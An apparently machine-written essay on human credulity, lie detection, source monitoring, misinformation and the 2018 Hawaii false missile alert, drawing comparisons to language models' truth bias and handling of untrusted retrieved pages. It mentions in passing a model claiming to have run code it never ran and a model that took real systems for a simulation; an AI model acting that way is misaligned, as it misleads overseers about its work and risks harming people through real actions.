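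This objection applies less to the Hopi experiment, because its students could answer "no information". But that option was for statements that had appeared without a label, so a student who remembered seeing a label but not what it said had no suitable answer.

Some philosophers still defend Spinoza's view. *Belief* points out that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted, just as they reason from beliefs. The prison sentences are an example, since participants were choosing a punishment rather than guessing a label.

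### When people know the statement is false

A statement that people know to be false can still influence them when they give it their full attention. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports as recordings read by a man and a woman. They told listeners which speaker's statements were false and came from unrelated cases. Half of the 74 listeners in the first experiment also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*.

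Distracted and undistracted listeners both judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime seem worse. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations for the distracted listeners and 0.57 for the others. This contradicts Gilbert's claim that distraction makes people accept false statements, but people still look just as credulous. The bias was much weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements as separate items in a list. False statements may be harder to set aside when they form part of a coherent story.

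A similar problem arises when a language model retrieves a web page labeled as untrusted. The page's claims are still in the prompt and can affect the answer despite the label.

Corrections have the same weakness. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on false information that continues to influence people after it has been corrected. In a well-known experiment, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the smoke. Removing a cause leaves a gap in the story, so a correction usually works better when it supplies another cause.

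### Judging lies from the message alone

In lie-detection experiments, people must decide whether a speaker is honest without checking what the speaker says. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

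People correctly identify 47% of lies but also mistake 39% of truths for lies, so their judgement that a statement is a lie has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. If 1 in 10 statements is a lie, an average person's judgement that a statement is a lie raises the probability from 10% to only about 12%. Police officers and judges do no better on average than students.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that believing people is still a good policy. In his truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. This assumption is usually correct because most people are honest most of the time. The advantage is hidden in experiments because typically half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines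 Bond and DePaulo's data with this difference in mind.

If *t* is the share of statements that are true, an average judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.61 × *t* + 0.47 × (1 − *t*)

When half of the statements are true, this calculation gives the familiar accuracy of 54%. When 90% are true, it gives about 60%, while someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that people judge the same way whatever the rate of lying, but this is not quite realistic. Street and Kingstone cite evidence that police officers tend to judge suspects' statements as lies, so people adjust to their circumstances, though not always by the right amount.

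Mistaken ideas about how liars behave only partly explain why people are bad at detecting lies. Levine (2018) reports that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. But *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combines studies of the signs people use, found that people's judgements depend strongly on whether the speaker seems incompetent and only weakly on eye contact. It attributes most of the difficulty to how little liars and honest people differ in their behaviour.

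Outside the laboratory, people who catch a lie have mostly relied on something other than the message, as the officers at NORAD did. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a recent lie, most described information from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Very few had used only how the liar spoke or behaved at the time.

### The argument that people are hard to fool

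Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental abilities for judging what others tell them. They reasoned that if listeners believed everything, speakers could gain so much by lying that listening would stop being worthwhile. Since communication has lasted, listeners must have some protection. In their account, people judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and compare the message with what they already believe. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

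Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, develops this case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that propaganda and advertising persuade far fewer people than most people think, and that people often repeat rumours without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a rifle, but hardly anyone else acted as most people would if they really thought children were in danger. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of experiments, likewise concludes that people can reject false information spontaneously.

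The evolutionary argument shows that listening must benefit people on average, but not that they can detect a particular lie. In a community where most statements are true, even unquestioning listeners would benefit. Mercier's argument about behaviour has a similar limit, because people may sincerely believe something but not act on it, out of fear or because they expect the police to handle the situation.

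Gilbert's results and the evidence for vigilance are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests, because vigilance needs either a speaker with a reputation or a claim that listeners can compare with what they already know. The sentence "A twyrin is a doctor" on a laboratory screen provides neither. People who receive a brief message about something unfamiliar are in a similar position, so the good sense they usually apply to friends and advertisements may not help them.

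### Remembering a claim without its source

Even a listener who judges a source correctly may later forget where a claim came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) call working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". They argue that people usually infer the source from what the memory is like, rather than retrieving a label that names it. A memory of something seen tends to include colours, sounds and a place, while a memory of something imagined contains more traces of the person's own thinking. The inference fails when someone has pictured a report so vividly that it resembles a memory of an event.

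Loftus and Hoffman (1989) give the example of Mike, who sees a robber take a calculator and a hammer from a shop. Before the police arrive, another customer tells him that she saw the robber take a calculator and a screwdriver. When the police ask Mike which tool he saw, he says a screwdriver. He presents a report as an observation, as a model does when it claims to have run code it never ran. Mike's error is perhaps harder to detect because he was there and most of his account is accurate.

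Experiments since the 1970s have produced the same error. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed people slides of a car at a stop sign and asked some of them a question that mentioned a yield sign. Later, 41% of those people correctly chose the slide with the stop sign, compared with 75% of those whose question had mentioned the stop sign.

This does not prove that the later report erased the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) repeated the test with a choice between the original object and one that nobody had mentioned. If people had seen a hammer and the misleading report had named a screwdriver, for example, they chose between a hammer and a wrench. Misled people did almost as well on this test as people who had not been misled. Those who chose the screwdriver on the original test may never have noticed the hammer and relied on the report, or they may have remembered both tools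 and trusted the report more. A witness who trusts the other customer's eyesight more than their own could reasonably repeat that customer's account, but should tell the police where it came from.

Reading a misleading account more slowly seems to help people resist it. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus ran four experiments with 570 people for *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986), which examined whether people resist such an account when they notice that it conflicts with what they saw. People who naturally read the account more slowly were less affected by it. They may have had more time to notice the conflict, although slow readers could also differ from fast ones in other ways.

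Time can also weaken distrust of a poor source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles and attributed each one to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, they attributed an article on whether nuclear submarines were feasible to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the trusted sources had changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen.

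Many of the students could still name the sources when asked, but they seem to have stopped connecting the source with the opinion. When Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded people of the source after a delay, the difference returned. Later research found that agreement with distrusted sources rises outright only under certain conditions, such as when people learn about the source after reading a persuasive message.

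A language model has an advantage here as long as the original text is still in its prompt, because the words "according to *Pravda*" remain there too. It loses this advantage if a summary replaces the text and leaves out the source. What a model remembers from training is more like the students' opinions after four weeks.

### The Turkish comparison in more detail

Karakaş and Şimşek come closer to a fair comparison than most, because people and models completed the same kind of sentence and neither could check the claim. Turkish speakers used the ending *-DI*, which signals witnessing or commitment, more often after trustworthy sources than after doubtful ones. The researchers conclude that people and models differ clearly.

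The models did three versions of the task. They completed the sentence freely, completed it after the prompt also told them to use the past tense, or chose between two words, one with *-DI* and one with *-mIş*, the ending for hearsay and inference. The table shows how often people and two of the models used *-DI*. The odds ratio is the odds of *-DI* after a trustworthy source divided by the odds after a doubtful one, so a value above 1 means *-DI* was more likely after a trustworthy source, as it was for people.

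| Who answered | After trustworthy source | After doubtful source | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 people, free completion | 67.7% | 51.8% | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, free completion | 98.5% | 88.9% | 8.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, told to use past tense | 97.9% | 84.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, choice of two words | 78.9% | 66.3% | 1.9 |
| Orbita-v0.1, free completion | 67.5% | 81.5% | 0.5 |
| Orbita-v0.1, told to use past tense | 76.0% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
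| Orbita-v0.1, choice of two words | 91.0% | 84.0% | 1.9 |

Orbita's shift reversed when the prompt asked for the past tense, which supports the conclusion that models are unstable. But only 44 of its 200 answers in that version were usable, so some of the change could be due to chance.

Gemma-3's results are closer to people's than the conclusion suggests. It used *-DI* in almost all its answers in the first two versions, which left little room for a large difference in percentage points. Measured in odds, the source affected its choices more than it affected people's, although the estimates of 8.1 and 8.5 are rough because it gave so few *-mIş* answers. When it had to choose between two words, its odds ratio matched people's.

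In the two-word version, eight of the nine models that usually gave an answer shifted in the same direction as people, by 1 to 16 points. None of the shifts was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of models. But each model contributed at most 200 codable answers, compared with 2,131 from people. With so few answers, a test would miss a shift as large as the human one more than half the time.

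Karakaş and Şimşek also score each model on how often it chose *-DI* after a trustworthy source and *-mIş* after a doubtful one. They describe the results as close to chance, with most models scoring 50% to 58%. The people would have scored 58% by the same measure. The people's preference for one ending is weak too, and it is reliable only as an average over many speakers. The study doesn't show how consistent each speaker was, which is the more natural comparison with a single model.

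Most of the models still did worse than people, often because they failed to produce a usable answer. The gap may be due more to how well small models handle Turkish word endings than to how they treat sources. The people also lived in Turkey and had years of experience with municipal text alerts and news from neighbours, which an identical prompt could not give the models.

### Truth bias in people and models

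Researchers have also given models the same lie-detection task as people. Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had several chatbots judge truthful and deceptive messages and found that the chatbots called more of them truthful than people did. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) collected 4,800 such judgements from eight models. Models trained to reason had a smaller truth bias than the others, but still a larger one than people usually have. Some advanced models, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1, recognised truths well but lies poorly.

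These models' bias towards "true" depends on the situation, however. In 2025, Markowitz and Levine used AI-generated judges in a series of deception experiments. In interrogations, the AI judges identified about 86% of lies but only about 20% of truths, because they called most statements lies. When the statements were people's descriptions of their friends, the AI judges leaned towards "true" again, as people do.

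The AI judges identified 86% of liars, compared with 47% for people, but they also called about 80% of honest speakers liars. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.80, or about 1.07, so an accusation from such a judge is even weaker evidence of lying than one from an average person.

It is also unclear how much doubt these models would express if they didn't have to answer "true" or "false". A model forced to choose may do what Street and Kingstone's students did and answer according to what is usually the case. Answers from 2024 and 2025 models are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

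### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed an official alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill. No missile had been launched. A correction reached the phones 38 minutes later.

The officer who sent the alert had also acted on a message. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer said he had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real. Other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise. He made the opposite mistake to Claude Mythos 5, which took real systems for a simulation.

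It was reasonable for everyone else to believe the alert. It came through an official system that people had little reason to distrust, and North Korea had tested long-range missiles the previous year. Hawaii had also resumed monthly tests of its attack-warning siren weeks before. People could not have spotted the error from the wording, because a real warning would have read the same way.

Many people took shelter in bathrooms, garages and public buildings, and some called relatives to say goodbye. Mercier infers from people's inaction that they don't fully believe a rumour, but what people did in Hawaii would be only weak evidence that they fully believed the alert. Sheltering takes little effort and might save a life, so it makes sense even if the alert has only a 1% chance of being true.

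People also tried to check the alert. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets from the 38 minutes and found that verifying the alert was one of the main themes, along with sharing it and reacting emotionally. Some people turned on the television or tried to reach the authorities, but the emergency phone lines were overloaded. The alert also appeared on television and radio, which may have looked like confirmation, although it came from the same agency.

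Better evidence existed. Within a few minutes, the military had told the state agency that there was no launch, and by about 8:20 the agency and a member of Congress had posted on social media that the alert was false. People who found these posts had to decide whether to believe a tweet over an emergency alert. The state hadn't ordered its outdoor sirens to sound, and in most places they were silent, although some did sound. The silence was useful evidence only for people who knew that a real attack should have set off the sirens.

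A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so by 8:35 the lack of any explosion was also a strong reason to doubt the alert. Anyone in Hawaii who knew the flight time could have concluded this 10 minutes before the correction. A model that knew the flight time but had only the text of the alert could not have, because it would also have needed a clock and some way to learn that nothing had happened.
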